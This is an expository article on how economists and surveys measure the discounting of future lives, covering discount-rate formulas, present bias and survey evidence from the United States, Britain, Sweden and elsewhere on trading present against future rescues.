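# How people weigh future deaths, disasters and human extinction

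## What it means to discount a future life

Economists, psychologists and philosophers study how people value lives lost or saved at different times, from next year to several centuries ahead. Some survey the public about how many lives saved in the future are as good as one life saved today. Others ask how bad it would be if a disaster killed most of humanity, or all of it. Governments face the same problem in practice whenever they regulate something that can kill people long afterwards. For example, people today pay to store nuclear waste safely, but some of the people this protects will live thousands of years from now.

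Suppose a government can fund only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A will save 100 people this year. Programme B will save 200 people in 20 years. Someone who picks A may think that a life saved later counts for less than a life saved now, much as a payment due in 20 years is worth less than the same payment today. Economists call this reduction in value *discounting*. The *discount rate* is the percentage by which the value of a benefit or harm falls for each year it lies in the future.

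### The formula

If r is the discount rate and t is the number of years, the number of later lives N that a person judges equal to one life now is

N = (1 + r)^t

If someone values saving one life now (A) and saving two lives in 20 years (B) equally, their discount rate r satisfies 2 = (1 + r)^20. The twentieth root of 2 is about 1.035, so r is about 3.5% a year. Someone with a higher rate will pick A, and someone with a lower rate will pick B. At a rate of zero, a life counts the same whenever it is saved, and at a negative rate, later lives count for more.

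The formula works like compound interest, so even modest rates have very large effects over long periods. At 3.5%, the number of future lives that count as equal to one life now doubles every 20 years, reaching 32 after a century, about 1,000 after two centuries and about 34 million after five. Someone who finds it reasonable to value one life now the same as two lives in 20 years may well balk at the 34 million figure, though the same rate produces both.

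The choice between A and B closely follows a question that researchers have put to the public. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households, many of which had to choose between saving 100 people from pollution now and saving 200 people 25 years later. A single answer of this kind gives only a limit: anyone who prefers the 100 has a rate above roughly 2.8%. The interviewers therefore asked a second question, with a better or worse offer depending on the first answer, to narrow the range. (Cropper and colleagues wrote the formula as N = e^(rt), which compounds continuously instead of once a year. The two versions differ little when the rate is low.)

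The formula comes from a model of individual choice that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. A person in the model weights well-being k years ahead by 1/(1 + r)^k and adds up the weighted years. Samuelson did not claim that people really choose like this, and he denied that the model had anything to do with welfare. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the model became standard anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula.

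### Constant and falling rates

With a constant discount rate, the relative value of lives at two dates depends only on the gap between the dates, not on how far away they are. Someone who would trade one life now for two lives in 20 years must also be willing to trade one life in 80 years for two lives in 100 years.

People often do not discount money at a constant rate. The economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need to receive later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, compounded continuously. Psychologists call this pattern of falling rates *hyperbolic discounting* because a hyperbolic curve often fits the answers better than a constant rate does.

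Cropper and colleagues applied such a curve to lives. In one of their models, the discount rate is inversely proportional to t, the number of years ahead, which makes N equal to t raised to a fixed power. If that power were one half, an invented figure, one life now would equal 5 lives in 25 years and 10 lives in 100 years. A constant rate that also gave 5 lives at 25 years would give 625 at 100 years. Because the two curves match at 25 years but differ by a factor of more than 60 at 100, we can't infer much about how people value lives in the far future from their answers about the near future unless we know the shape of the curve.

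The evidence that discount rates fall steadily over time is weaker than it looks, however. When Frederick and colleagues plotted the average rate in each published study against its time horizon, the rate fell as the horizon grew, but the fall disappeared once they left out studies with horizons of a year or less. They also describe an experiment by Daniel Read, who asked about a 24-month delay and then about each of the three eight-month periods within it. The rates for the three periods were about equal, but together they implied more discounting than the single question about 24 months. People may discount more per year when the same stretch of time is divided into smaller pieces. If so, a survey about 5 years and a survey about 100 years could produce different yearly rates from people who have no particular view about the far future.

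*Present bias* is an extra preference for what happens now, beyond what a constant discount rate would produce. Economists usually represent it with the *beta-delta model*, which gives an outcome today a weight of 1 and an outcome in t years a weight of β × δ^t. Here δ (delta) is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and β (beta), which is less than 1, reduces the weight of every later outcome by the same proportion, whether it is one year away or fifty. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next, and only later did economists use it to explain why individuals save too little.

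If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.98, saving one life now is worth the same as saving about 2 lives next year or about 3 lives in 20 years. The first year of delay cuts a life's weight by about half, and each further year cuts what is left by only 2%. Suppose a person can save either 100 people in year 20 or 110 people in year 21. Seen from today, β halves the weight of both groups, and the extra ten people outweigh the additional year's 2% discount, so the person prefers to wait. When year 20 arrives, the 100 count in full while the 110 count as about 54, so the same person prefers the earlier rescue. Experimenters have found reversals like this with money. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson argued that people with such preferences have a motive to restrict their own future choices.

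Present bias may not carry over from money to strangers' lives. A person who takes $100 today can spend it, but a survey respondent who picks the programme that saves lives sooner may get only the satisfaction of dealing with an urgent problem.

### Why someone might choose the earlier rescue

A discount rate describes how much less people value a later outcome, but doesn't explain why. Frederick and colleagues therefore separate *time discounting*, which covers any reason for caring less about a later outcome, from *time preference*, which means preferring to have something sooner simply because it is sooner. Here, *pure time preference* means giving a life or benefit less weight only because it comes later. Very few real choices isolate it, because earlier and later outcomes usually differ in other ways too.

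One such difference is doubt about whether a programme will work. Budgets get cut, governments change, and a programme meant to save 200 people in 20 years may save nobody. The standard way to account for this is *expected value*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A programme with a 50% chance of saving 200 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives. Someone who gives programme B that chance of success should be indifferent between A and B on this measure. Their indifference would imply a discount rate of 3.5%, even though they value every life equally.

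People may also hope that medicine or engineering will solve the problem before the 20 years are up. The later programme would then add less than it promises, because some of the 200 would survive without it. Cropper and colleagues asked people who had chosen the earlier rescue every time to explain why in their own words. Among those whose choices involved delays of 25 and 50 years, 31% said that technological progress would provide the means to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. The researchers suspected that people who cited technology were not answering the intended question, which was about the value of lives rather than the cost of saving them. They allowed that these people might instead think future generations should look after themselves.

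Another 32% said one should live day by day. Of the common answers, this is the closest to pure time preference, though it could also reflect a view about which problems a government should tackle first.

Closeness to people now alive is a separate matter. It includes self-interest, since the respondent or a relative might be among the 100, and a weaker sense of kinship with living strangers. The surveys give mixed evidence about self-interest. In the national survey, 40% of respondents said that they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than the rest to choose the earlier rescue. People with children under 18 at home did discount more heavily when the delay was 25 years or longer, but not when it was 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues explain this by parents' wish to protect their children while they are still children. If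 so, the parents' higher rate reflects when their own children need help, and is weak evidence of how they value a stranger's life in 2100.

Finally, some people hold that those who exist have claims on us which merely possible people lack. Unlike the other reasons, this one depends on when a person is born, not on when they are saved. Most of the people whom programme B would save in 20 years are probably alive already, so on this view the delay should make little difference. A programme that saves lives in 150 years would save only people who do not yet exist, so it could count for far less. The *non-identity problem* complicates this view. Large policies change who meets whom and when, and so change which people are born. After a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. On some accounts a policy cannot harm such people, since without it they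 would never have lived. Few philosophers conclude from this that their suffering does not matter.

### One's own future and other people's

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, draws two distinctions between kinds of discounting. The first is between discounting a future outcome because it will bring less *utility* (the economists' term for well-being) and discounting the future utility itself. The second is between discounting one's own future utility and discounting the utility of other people who will be alive in the future.

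The first distinction is between doubts or hopes about technology and pure time preference, which means valuing well-being less because it comes later. A rescue that will probably fail brings less well-being on average, so people can give it less weight without any pure time preference. The second distinction, between discounting one's own future and discounting other people's, is easy to miss because economists use the same formula and often the same word for both. A smoker who discounts the future accepts a risk to himself, whereas a voter who picks programme A leaves 200 other people to die.

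The best-known defence of discounting one's own future does not extend to other people's. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's connection to his later self weakens as his hopes, plans and loves change, and that it can't be irrational to care less about a self with whom one shares less. That is an argument about what happens within a single life. (It also seems a poor description of why people are impatient. Frederick and colleagues report only one study that looked for a link between discount rates for money and how stable people thought their identity was, and that study found none.)

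A life saved 20 years from now can belong to someone alive today or to someone not yet born, and Cropper and Portney (1990), in *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs*, show why the difference matters for policy. Asbestos causes cancer some 20 to 40 years after exposure, so removing it today protects people who are now alive, later in their lives, whereas nuclear waste mostly threatens people not yet born. Someone saved from asbestos cancer at 60 also gains fewer years than someone saved from an accident at 40, and a person may prefer the immediate rescue for that reason alone. A survey question that leaves out the ages of the people saved can't rule out this explanation.

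### Whether pure time preference is defensible

Most moral philosophers who have written on the subject reject pure time preference between generations. John Rawls saw no grounds for it, and Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time cannot make their needs more or less pressing. Economists are more divided. In the debate over climate policy, William Nordhaus used a rate of pure time preference of 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity might die out in any given year. One person's well-being now counts as much as that of about 4.4 people a century later at Nordhaus's rate, and about 1.1 at Stern's.

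The most interesting defence rests on partiality. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, where 𝛿 is the rate of pure time preference and not the delta of present bias, Mogensen points out that a man may care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. In the same way, people may be entitled to care more about their children's generation than about their grandchildren's, and so on. Parfit had objected that such ties cannot excuse inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that ties do affect what we may do to people, since it seems much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one person, even to save five, if that person is your own child.

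Cropper and Portney argue that even a planner who cares equally about every generation, and so has no pure time preference, may have reason to discount future lives. Money that a government does not spend on saving future lives could earn a return and leave future people richer. If money can compensate people for a higher risk of death, the future benefits of a life-saving programme should be discounted at the rate that capital earns. The argument's weakness, which they acknowledge, is that no institution may exist to ensure that future people receive the compensation. The argument also fails if the budget is fixed and can be spent only on saving lives.

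Hemel and Masur (2026), in *Valuing Future Lives*, argue that American regulators substantially discount deaths prevented in the medium and long term, and that this biases agencies against rules on air pollution and motor safety. They argue that agencies should presume future lives to be worth as much as present ones.

Surveys can show how ordinary people value future lives, which philosophical arguments cannot. But surveys must be done with care, because Frederick (2003) found that many ways of asking the question revealed no preference for the present generation.

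## How many lives saved later people accept in place of one saved now

In October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on products containing asbestos. The agency had discounted the rules' future costs but counted each life saved equally, whatever the year. The court objected to this, among other things, and the White House's budget office had criticised the agency for the same reason. By then Cropper, Aydede and Portney had been surveying the public on the issue for almost a year. Resources for the Future, the research institute where Cropper and Portney worked, presented the surveys in 1992 as a way to find out whether ordinary people think a life saved later counts for less.

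### The American surveys

They put their questions into two telephone polls run by the University of Maryland, and then into a national survey. In November and December 1990, interviewers called about 1,000 households in Maryland. They asked half of them about lives saved 25 years ahead and the other half about lives saved 100 years ahead. In the spring of 1991 they asked 564 households in and around Washington about a delay of 50 years. That autumn they reached a random national sample of 1,000 households and asked about delays of 5 and 10 years. About 2,600 households therefore answered questions about timing. (The total passes 3,000 because other households in the Washington poll answered questions only about the ages of the people saved.)

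Interviewers told each household that pollution might kill some Americans every year. Without new programmes, 100 people would die this year and 200 would die 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. The interviewers named no pollutant and did not explain how either programme worked. Cropper and colleagues had tried more realistic questions about hazardous waste and drinking water in written pretests, but the answers made little sense. Support for the future programme did not rise when it saved more lives, because people were reacting to other details, such as incinerators, which they disliked. In *Discounting Human Lives* (1991), their first report of the results, they add that the wording put respondents in the position of deciding for society, not for themselves.

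Each person made two choices and didn't have to name a number. In Maryland, the second question changed the number of later lives to a figure drawn at random. In the Washington poll, interviewers kept the numbers the same but changed the delay to 25 years for people who had chosen to save lives now and to 100 years for everyone else.

The researchers then calculated the share of people who preferred saving lives now at each ratio of lives. With a 25-year delay, 68% preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 200 later. About half still preferred saving 100 now when the later programme saved 500, and 38% did when it saved 4,000. Cropper and colleagues put the median, the ratio at which opinion splits evenly, at six later lives for one life now. They calculated the medians for the other delays in the same way.

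| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now (median) | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 18% |
| 10 years | 3 | 12% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.9% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.9% |

The rates in the table compound once a year. Cropper and colleagues used continuously compounded rates, which are a little lower for some delays (16.8% at 5 years and 3.8% at 100 years). They published these rates in 1992, in *Rates of Time Preference for Saving Lives*, and a fuller account in 1994.

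### What the falling rate means

At a constant discount rate of 7.4%, one life now would be worth about 6 lives in 25 years and 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or about 1,300, in 100 years. The actual median for 100 years was 45. The 25- and 100-year figures can be compared fairly directly because both groups came from the same Maryland poll. The 5-, 10- and 50-year figures come from other polls, so the exact shape of the curve between them is less certain.

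A falling discount rate means that an extra year of delay matters less the further away it is. Delaying a rescue by 50 years multiplies the number of lives people want by 11, while another 50 years multiplies it by only about 4. Much of the discounting happens in the first five years. By then people already want more than two lives for one, and the increase from there to 45 lives at year 100 works out to only about 3.2% a year.

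Cropper and colleagues tried two curves for the discount rate, and neither fitted well at all delays. A rate that falls in a straight line starts at 34% and reaches zero before year 12 when fitted to the short delays, but starts at about 9% and reaches zero only after 122 years when fitted to the long ones. With a rate inversely proportional to the delay, the best fit was roughly N = t^0.8, where N is the number of lives saved after t years that is equivalent to one saved now. That gives 13 lives at 25 years, about twice what people wanted.

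The beta-delta model, which they did not try, fits better. With β at 0.42 and a yearly rate of 3%, it gives 2.8, 3.2, 5, 10 and 46 lives for the five delays. Matching five numbers by adjusting two parameters is not hard, so this is only suggestive. If the model is right, people distinguish sharply between a rescue now and a rescue later, and care much less about how much later.

The medians also imply a reversal like those found in experiments with money. Judged from today, saving 11 lives in year 50 and saving 45 in year 100 are worth the same, since each is worth saving one life now. But if people in year 50 answer as Americans did in 1991, they will want 121 lives saved in year 100 in place of the 11.

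### People who always chose the present

Answers varied widely around the medians. With a delay of 100 years, 47% of people chose to save 100 lives now over 7,000 later. In the Washington poll, the share choosing the present stayed at about 44% as the number of lives saved 50 years later rose from 1,000 to 15,000. About 10% of people preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. Some of them said they felt responsible for future generations, and Cropper and colleagues thought others may have felt the government was doing too little for the future.

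The medians for long delays are sensitive to small changes in the sample because so many people kept choosing to save a life now, even when offered many more lives later. At 100 years the median was 45 lives, but 47% still preferred to save one life now when the alternative was 70 lives later. If another three or four people in every hundred had done the same, the median would have been above 70.

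Some people who chose to save lives now would have switched if enough lives could be saved later. In the national survey, interviewers asked those who had initially chosen the present whether any number of future lives would change their minds. Those who said that no number would made up 12% of everyone asked about a ten-year delay, so no discount rate describes their choices.

Many may have refused because they expected future lives to be saved some other way. In the Maryland poll, 47% of those who chose the present both times picked this from a list as their main reason. When Cropper and colleagues excluded these respondents, and those in the Washington poll who gave a similar answer, the average rate fell from about 8% to 6.5% at 25 years and from about 3% to 2.7% at 100 years. This expectation therefore explains only part of the preference for the present, at least if people reported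 their reasons accurately.

People who always chose the present were also less likely to cite technological progress when the delay was short. In the national survey, 23% of them did, compared with 31% in the Washington poll, where the delays were 25 and 50 years. Another 21% said that people should live day by day, 11% said that the future was uncertain, and 7% said that the life saved now might be their own or a relative's. Of those in the Washington poll who always chose the future, half said they wanted to make the future better, and 29% said that the programme would save more lives.

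Older respondents discounted future lives more, with each additional ten years of age adding about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate for delays of 25 years or longer. Black respondents also had higher rates than others with similar incomes and education, which Cropper and colleagues thought might reflect cultural factors or shorter life expectancy. Income and education made no difference, although people on low incomes usually discount money more heavily. The researchers saw no reason why poorer people should value strangers' future lives less.

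### Lives compared with money

Cropper and colleagues also asked the national sample to imagine winning a lottery and choosing between $10,000 now and a larger sum in five or ten years. The discount rates for money were about 20% over five years and 10% over ten, compared with about 17% and 11% for lives. The researchers found this similarity "comforting", since the budget office wanted agencies to discount lives at the same rate as costs. People who always took the money immediately also tended to discount lives more.

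The agreement between the median rates for lives and money is weaker evidence than it seems. Cropper and colleagues estimated a starting rate for lives of 37% among the half of the sample who answered the lottery question first, and 30% among those who started with lives. Thinking about a lottery may have led some people to treat lives like winnings. Individual rates for lives were also about twice as spread out as rates for money, so there was less consensus about lives. The comparison covers only five and ten years, so it doesn't show that people would discount money and lives equally over a century.

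### The ages of the people saved

The questions about timing did not mention anyone's age. Cropper and colleagues asked about age separately, using two medical programmes that would both save lives immediately. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the other would save a number that varied from 100 to 6,000 from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. When the second programme saved 1,000 people, 56% of respondents preferred to save the 200 young people. When it saved 2,000, 48% did. The researchers estimated that the median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old equal to saving about seven 60-year-olds.

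The number of years of life saved did not fully explain people's choices. If it had, they would have valued saving one 20-year-old about as much as saving three 60-year-olds. About 40% of respondents preferred saving 200 people aged 40, who would gain 7,600 years between them, to saving 6,000 people aged 60, who would gain 120,000. The value people placed on a life also did not simply fall with age. They valued saving one 40-year-old about as much as saving one 20-year-old, and saving one 30-year-old as much as saving eleven 60-year-olds. In the researchers' model, people most wanted to save those aged 28. The researchers suggest that people may give extra weight to those raising children. Older respondents favoured the young as much as younger respondents did.

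A more recent study in several countries found a milder preference for the young. Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life* reports that about two-thirds of people chose to vaccinate one 55-year-old rather than one 75-year-old. On average, they would give up about two and a half 75-year-olds to save one 55-year-old, slightly fewer than the three they would give up if they counted only years of life saved. But this study asked about vaccines and compared different ages from the earlier study, so it doesn't show that public opinion has changed since 1991.

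Deaths that come after a long delay often come at older ages, as with asbestos cancers. If the two American medians can be multiplied, saving one 20-year-old now is worth as much as saving 42 people aged 60 in 25 years. Cropper and colleagues did not ask anyone to make that choice, and multiplying would count age twice for anyone who gave less weight to later rescues partly because they imagined older victims.

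### Other countries and longer delays

Economists in Sweden asked 850 people from the general population to choose between saving lives in their own generation and in future ones. They gave each of three groups a different delay, and estimated discount rates of 25% a year over 20 years, 12% over 50 years and 8% over 100 years. The rates fell with longer delays, as in America, but were much higher. At 8%, compounded yearly, one life now is worth about 2,200 lives in a century, nearly 50 times the American median.

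The wording may explain some of this gap. The American question mentioned only dates, whereas the Swedish question asked respondents to compare their own generation with others, which could have encouraged them to favour their own. But *Time preferences for the very long term* (Chapman, 2001) gives a reason to doubt this. Across three experiments, Chapman found that people's discount rates between generations were quite similar to their rates within one, although some economists had argued that people should use lower rates between generations. In the first experiment, rates were lower for delays of 30 to 900 years than for delays of 1 to 30 years. This suggests that how far away an outcome is matters more than which generation it falls in.

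Rates seem to be higher still in poorer countries. Poulos and Whittington (2000), in *Time preferences for life-saving programs*, surveyed people in six less developed countries in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. Rates varied significantly by country and were not constant over time, but they were much higher than those found in the United States and Western Europe. *Explaining environmental health behaviors*, a later paper on rural India, reports that the survey's choices were between lives saved now and lives saved 2 to 10 years later. Short delays produce high yearly rates in rich countries too, so a fair comparison would be with the American figures for 5 and 10 years, not with the 3.9% for a century. Doubts about whether a programme will last may also be more common where governments are less reliable.

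Italians gave answers close to the American ones, at least for a delay of ten years. Alberini, Tonin and Turvani (2009), in *Rates of Time Preferences for Saving Lives in the Hazardous Waste Site Context*, asked people to choose between saving 100 lives now and a varying number later, and estimated a constant discount rate of 12% a year. A hyperbolic curve gave a similar result at ten years, their shortest delay, but discounted lives less heavily at longer delays. By their estimates, the less permanent of two plans for cleaning up a heavily contaminated area in Italy was more cost-effective, because rates this high give little weight to the lives that a lasting clean-up would save later.

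Cairns and van der Pol used answers from the general public to test a constant discount rate against two kinds of falling rate. Their paper, *Constant and decreasing timing aversion for saving lives*, found substantial evidence that the rate falls. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) report in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* that an earlier study by Horowitz and Carson found average rates between 4.5% and 12.8% for lives saved three to five years later. Even the highest of these is well below the 17% that Cropper and colleagues found at five years.

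Guyse and colleagues gave 101 American undergraduates several ways to spread a fixed number of rescues over three years and asked them to rate each from 1 to 10. In one version the choices were to save all 24 people this year, all 24 in two years' time, or eight people every year. The students tended to prefer an even spread, whereas someone who discounts future lives at any positive rate should give the highest rating to saving everyone this year. People choosing between two programmes may also prefer an even spread, but a choice between now and later gives them no way to express it. The sample was small and young, with a median age of 21, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public.

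SoGive, a group that advises charity donors, surveyed people about much longer delays. According to its *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today* (2019), most respondents valued a million people in the far future above one person today. If the million people lived 500 years from now, this preference would imply a discount rate below about 2.8% a year. At 3.9%, the rate that Americans gave for a century, it would take about 185 million people living 500 years from now to outweigh one person today. If both groups of respondents are representative, the rate must keep falling after the first hundred years.

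Questions about such distances may also be easier to answer than they look. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes interviews in which people struggled to discuss the value of far-future lives in the abstract but felt able to say whether they would rather save one life today or some number of lives in 500 years.

In surveys that asked people to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later, the typical respondent wanted more than one later life for each life now. Researchers who tested whether people discount future lives at a constant annual rate generally found that they don't. Estimates of the annual rate for a ten-year delay are about 12% in both the United States and Italy, but estimates for a century range from 3.9% in the United States to 8% in Sweden. All of these rates come from choices between life-saving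 programmes, the method that Frederick (2003) challenged in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*.

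## Whether these answers show that future lives are valued less

When people want 45 lives saved a century from now in place of one life saved today, their answer shows that they value each later life about one forty-fifth as much only if they are weighing just the value of lives. They would also have to give much the same answer to a differently worded question.

Doubt alone could produce the figure of 45. Suppose a respondent gives a life saved now a value of 1 and a life saved later a value of v, and thinks the later programme has a probability p of working. If she expects the present programme to work, she judges the two equally good when

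N × p × v = 1

A survey measures how many later lives people treat as equal to one present life, but not how likely they think the programme is to work or how much they value each later life. Someone who is sure the programme will work and values a later life at 1/45 of a present one will answer 45. So will someone who values every life equally but gives the programme about a 2% chance of working, and someone who values later lives at one-fifth and gives it a one-in-nine chance.

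### Asking in different ways

Frederick had already questioned the usual conclusion in his dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000). For his 2003 paper, he surveyed 401 registered voters and students to compare seven *elicitation formats*, or ways of asking people about their preferences. Discount rates differed widely between formats, and many formats revealed no preference for the present generation. He attributed the differences to the considerations, such as uncertainty, that each format evoked or suppressed.

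*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a choice between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 "in your generation". The other would save 100 in your generation, 100 in your children's and 100 in your grandchildren's. About 80% of respondents chose the equal split.

Both programmes save 300 people, so anyone who discounts future lives at all should choose the first. If the children's generation comes 25 years later and the grandchildren's 50, then at the medians that Cropper, Aydede and Portney reported, those two generations' 200 lives are worth about 26 present lives (100/6 + 100/11). The second programme is then worth about 126 present lives, against 300 for the first.

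The 80% figure doesn't prove that people value every generation equally. Respondents had only two options, and someone whose ideal was 150, 100 and 50 would probably have picked the equal split because it was closer. The format also raises the issue of fairness, which a choice between two dates mostly leaves out. A person may care a little less about later generations and still think it wrong to leave them with nothing.

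Other experiments suggest that people care about how rescues are spread over time. Students in a study by Guyse and colleagues tended to prefer an even spread. In research published by the EPA, researchers also asked about whole sequences. People wanted their health and the quality of air and water to stay constant or improve, but preferred income to come early. For lives saved, the researchers found preferences for both steeply decreasing and constant sequences. Only the decreasing sequences put most of the rescues in the early years, as someone who discounts future lives would want.

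Frederick also compared *choice* questions, in which respondents pick one of two programmes, as in the American telephone surveys, with *matching* questions, in which they fill in a blank, such as the number of lives saved in 25 years that would be as good as 100 saved now. Matching gave lower discount rates. Ahlbrecht and Weber, in 1997, and Read and Roelofsma, in 2003, asked the same people both kinds of question and got the same result. One hypothesis is that people making a choice want the earlier outcome and pay more attention to the delay, while people filling in a blank focus on the amounts. None of these researchers varied the order of the questions, so answering one kind may have influenced answers to the other.

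### Why the form of the question matters so much

Most of the detailed evidence on how an opening offer affects later answers comes from experiments with money. In choice questions, people's discount rates tend to drift towards the rate that would make the first pair of options equal. If the same thing happens with lives, it may have affected the Maryland poll, which opened with 100 lives now against 200 later at both delays. Those options are equal at a rate of 2.8% a year over 25 years but only 0.7% over a century, so the opening offer could explain some of the fall in the discount rate between the two delays. It may also have held both estimates down, since the final rates, 7.4% and 3.9%, were well above these starting points.

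Choice questions also create a bias in the other direction. They usually pair a small early reward with a larger later one, and respondents may infer that they should want something extra for waiting. Matching questions avoid both problems because they give respondents no number to react to.

But matching also has problems. When asked what sum in n years would equal $100 today, many people multiply $100 by n. Someone who used this rule for lives would say that one life today equals 25 lives in 25 years or 100 lives in 100 years. The implied yearly discount rates are 13.7% and 4.7%, so this person would appear to have a falling discount rate without having thought about discounting.

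The direction of the question also matters. Frederick and Read found that when people named the amount in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a yearly discount rate of about 17%. When people named the amount today that would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which implies a rate of about 2.3%. Researchers who ask only how many later lives equal one present life, without asking the reverse, cannot know whether they would find a similar gap.

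People may also care about timing mainly when a question draws attention to it. The economist George Loewenstein asked two groups of students how much they would pay for a $100 restaurant certificate. One group's certificate was valid immediately and the other's only after six months, but both groups offered about the same amount. When he asked directly about changing the date, students with the delayed certificate would pay $10 to use it six months sooner, and those with the immediate one wanted $23 to wait. Restaurant meals are very different from strangers' lives, but the result suggests a reason to distrust any survey that asks people to compare two dates. Someone who judges a single long-term programme on its own may give the date little thought.

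### British choices between generations

Graham and colleagues built on Frederick's equal-split question in a much larger survey. Between 2013 and 2015, interviewers from the UK's Office for National Statistics questioned nearly 10,000 adults face to face. The sample was random, and between 50% and 55% of the people approached took part.

Respondents read that the government was considering three health policies. All three would start next year, last for 30 years and cost the same, but the government could afford only one. Policy A would save 3 million lives in the respondent's generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. Policy B would save nobody in the respondent's generation and 3 million in each of the other two. Policy C would save 2 million in each generation.

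More than half chose C. The researchers worried that people had picked it only because it looked fair, so in later months they changed C to save 1 million, 2 million and 3 million lives, in that order. They then asked other respondents about policies to prevent disastrous floods, using the same two versions of C but with hundreds of floods in place of millions of lives.

| Question | A: most for own generation | B: nothing for own generation | C | No preference |
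|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, C equal | 13% | 26% | 54% | 8% |
| Lives, C rising | 23% | 22% | 51% | 5% |
| Floods, C equal | 29% | 26% | 40% | 6% |
| Floods, C rising | 32% | 21% | 40% | 8% |

The percentages leave out people who gave no answer, and some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

Every health policy saves 6 million lives in total, so choosing between them implies something about how a respondent weights each generation. If a life in the respondent's generation has a weight of 1, a life in the children's generation a weight of a, and a life in the grandchildren's generation a weight of b, then policy A is worth 3 + 2a + b, in millions, and the equal policy C is worth 2 + 2a + 2b. The difference is 1 − b, so anyone who gives the grandchildren's generation less than full weight should prefer A to C. The same is true for the rising version of C, where the difference is 2 − 2b.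 Anyone who gives both later generations less than full weight should also prefer A to B, and anyone who gives both more than full weight should prefer B to everything else.

Policy C is therefore not the best option for people who discount later generations or for people who favour them. People who value all three generations equally have no reason to prefer any policy, unless they also care about how the lives are spread. Most people who chose C must have cared about the spread or had some other reason unrelated to discounting.

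One such reason is that C was always the middle option. In both versions it gave the respondent's own generation less than A and more than B, and people often avoid options that look extreme. This may be why the share choosing C hardly changed when the researchers took equality away. The share choosing A rose by ten points, so equality itself had probably attracted some people.

For the same reason, the share choosing A does not measure how many people discount future lives. Someone who gives her grandchildren's generation slightly less weight may still choose C because it seems fairer. Still, the British answers differ sharply from those in the American surveys. In Maryland, 68% chose to save 100 people now over 200 people in 25 years. In Britain, fewer than a quarter chose the health policy that favoured their own generation, though it meant no overall loss of life.

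Asking about generations instead of dates can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish survey did that too and its discount rates were higher than the American ones. But the British question named "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation", which may have made people think of their own families. The question also differed slightly with the respondent's age, since a 70-year-old's grandchildren's generation may already be in school, while a 20-year-old's is decades from being born.

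Respondents favoured their own generation more when the policies concerned floods. Graham and colleagues chose floods because they suspected that preventing damage to buildings would lack the emotional pull of saving children's lives, and the results fit that suspicion. But the first flood interviews took place in the months after exceptionally heavy rain and flooding in Britain, so people may have wanted protection soon because they had just seen the damage floods can cause.

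Older people were more likely to choose A on both subjects. On saving lives, people who had never been responsible for children were also more likely to choose A than those who had brought up children in the past, with odds 41% higher in one version and 54% higher in the other. Cropper and colleagues had found that people with children at home discounted more at long delays. The two results may not conflict, because saving lives now protects a parent's children in the American question, whereas the British question put the children in a separate group.

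### Holding certainty equal

If people favour the present only because the future is uncertain, they should stop doing so when present and future rescues are equally likely to succeed. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law et al., 2024) tested this in some of its six experiments, which involved 5,095 Americans recruited online.

In one experiment, 489 people chose between saving one person now, with 50% certainty, and saving one person in the future. The certainty of the future rescue rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the future person lived 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. Law et al. estimated the certainty at which each respondent switched to the future person. Someone who chose the present person at 70% and the future person at 80% got a switching point of 75%. In another experiment, 499 people made the same choices, except that the future rescue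 would save ten people.

| Years from now | Certainty needed to save one future person | Certainty needed to save ten future people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 62.7% |

On average, people still chose to save the person alive now when both options were equally certain, and they wanted more certainty the further in the future the other person lived. But the preference was small: they valued a 50% chance of saving one person now the same as a 58.4% chance of saving one person in 100 years, which implies that about 1.2 future lives equal one present life. The American median for the same delay was 45 future lives per present life.

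The column for ten people complicates this comparison. If saving ten people is ten times as good as saving one, the certainty needed at 100 years should have fallen from 58.4% to about 6%, but it fell only to 51.8%. Taken literally, that answer implies that one present life is worth more than ten future lives, and Law et al. titled their paper accordingly. But the implied exchange rate rose from 1.2 to 10.4 mainly because they offered ten lives instead of one.

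People may have paid more attention to the percentages than to the number of lives. Someone who always picks the likelier rescue and favours the present in a tie would switch between 50% and 60%, giving a switching point of 55%. Most of the averages in the table are within about eight points of that. If many people answered this way, the figures are weak evidence of how much they value a future life.

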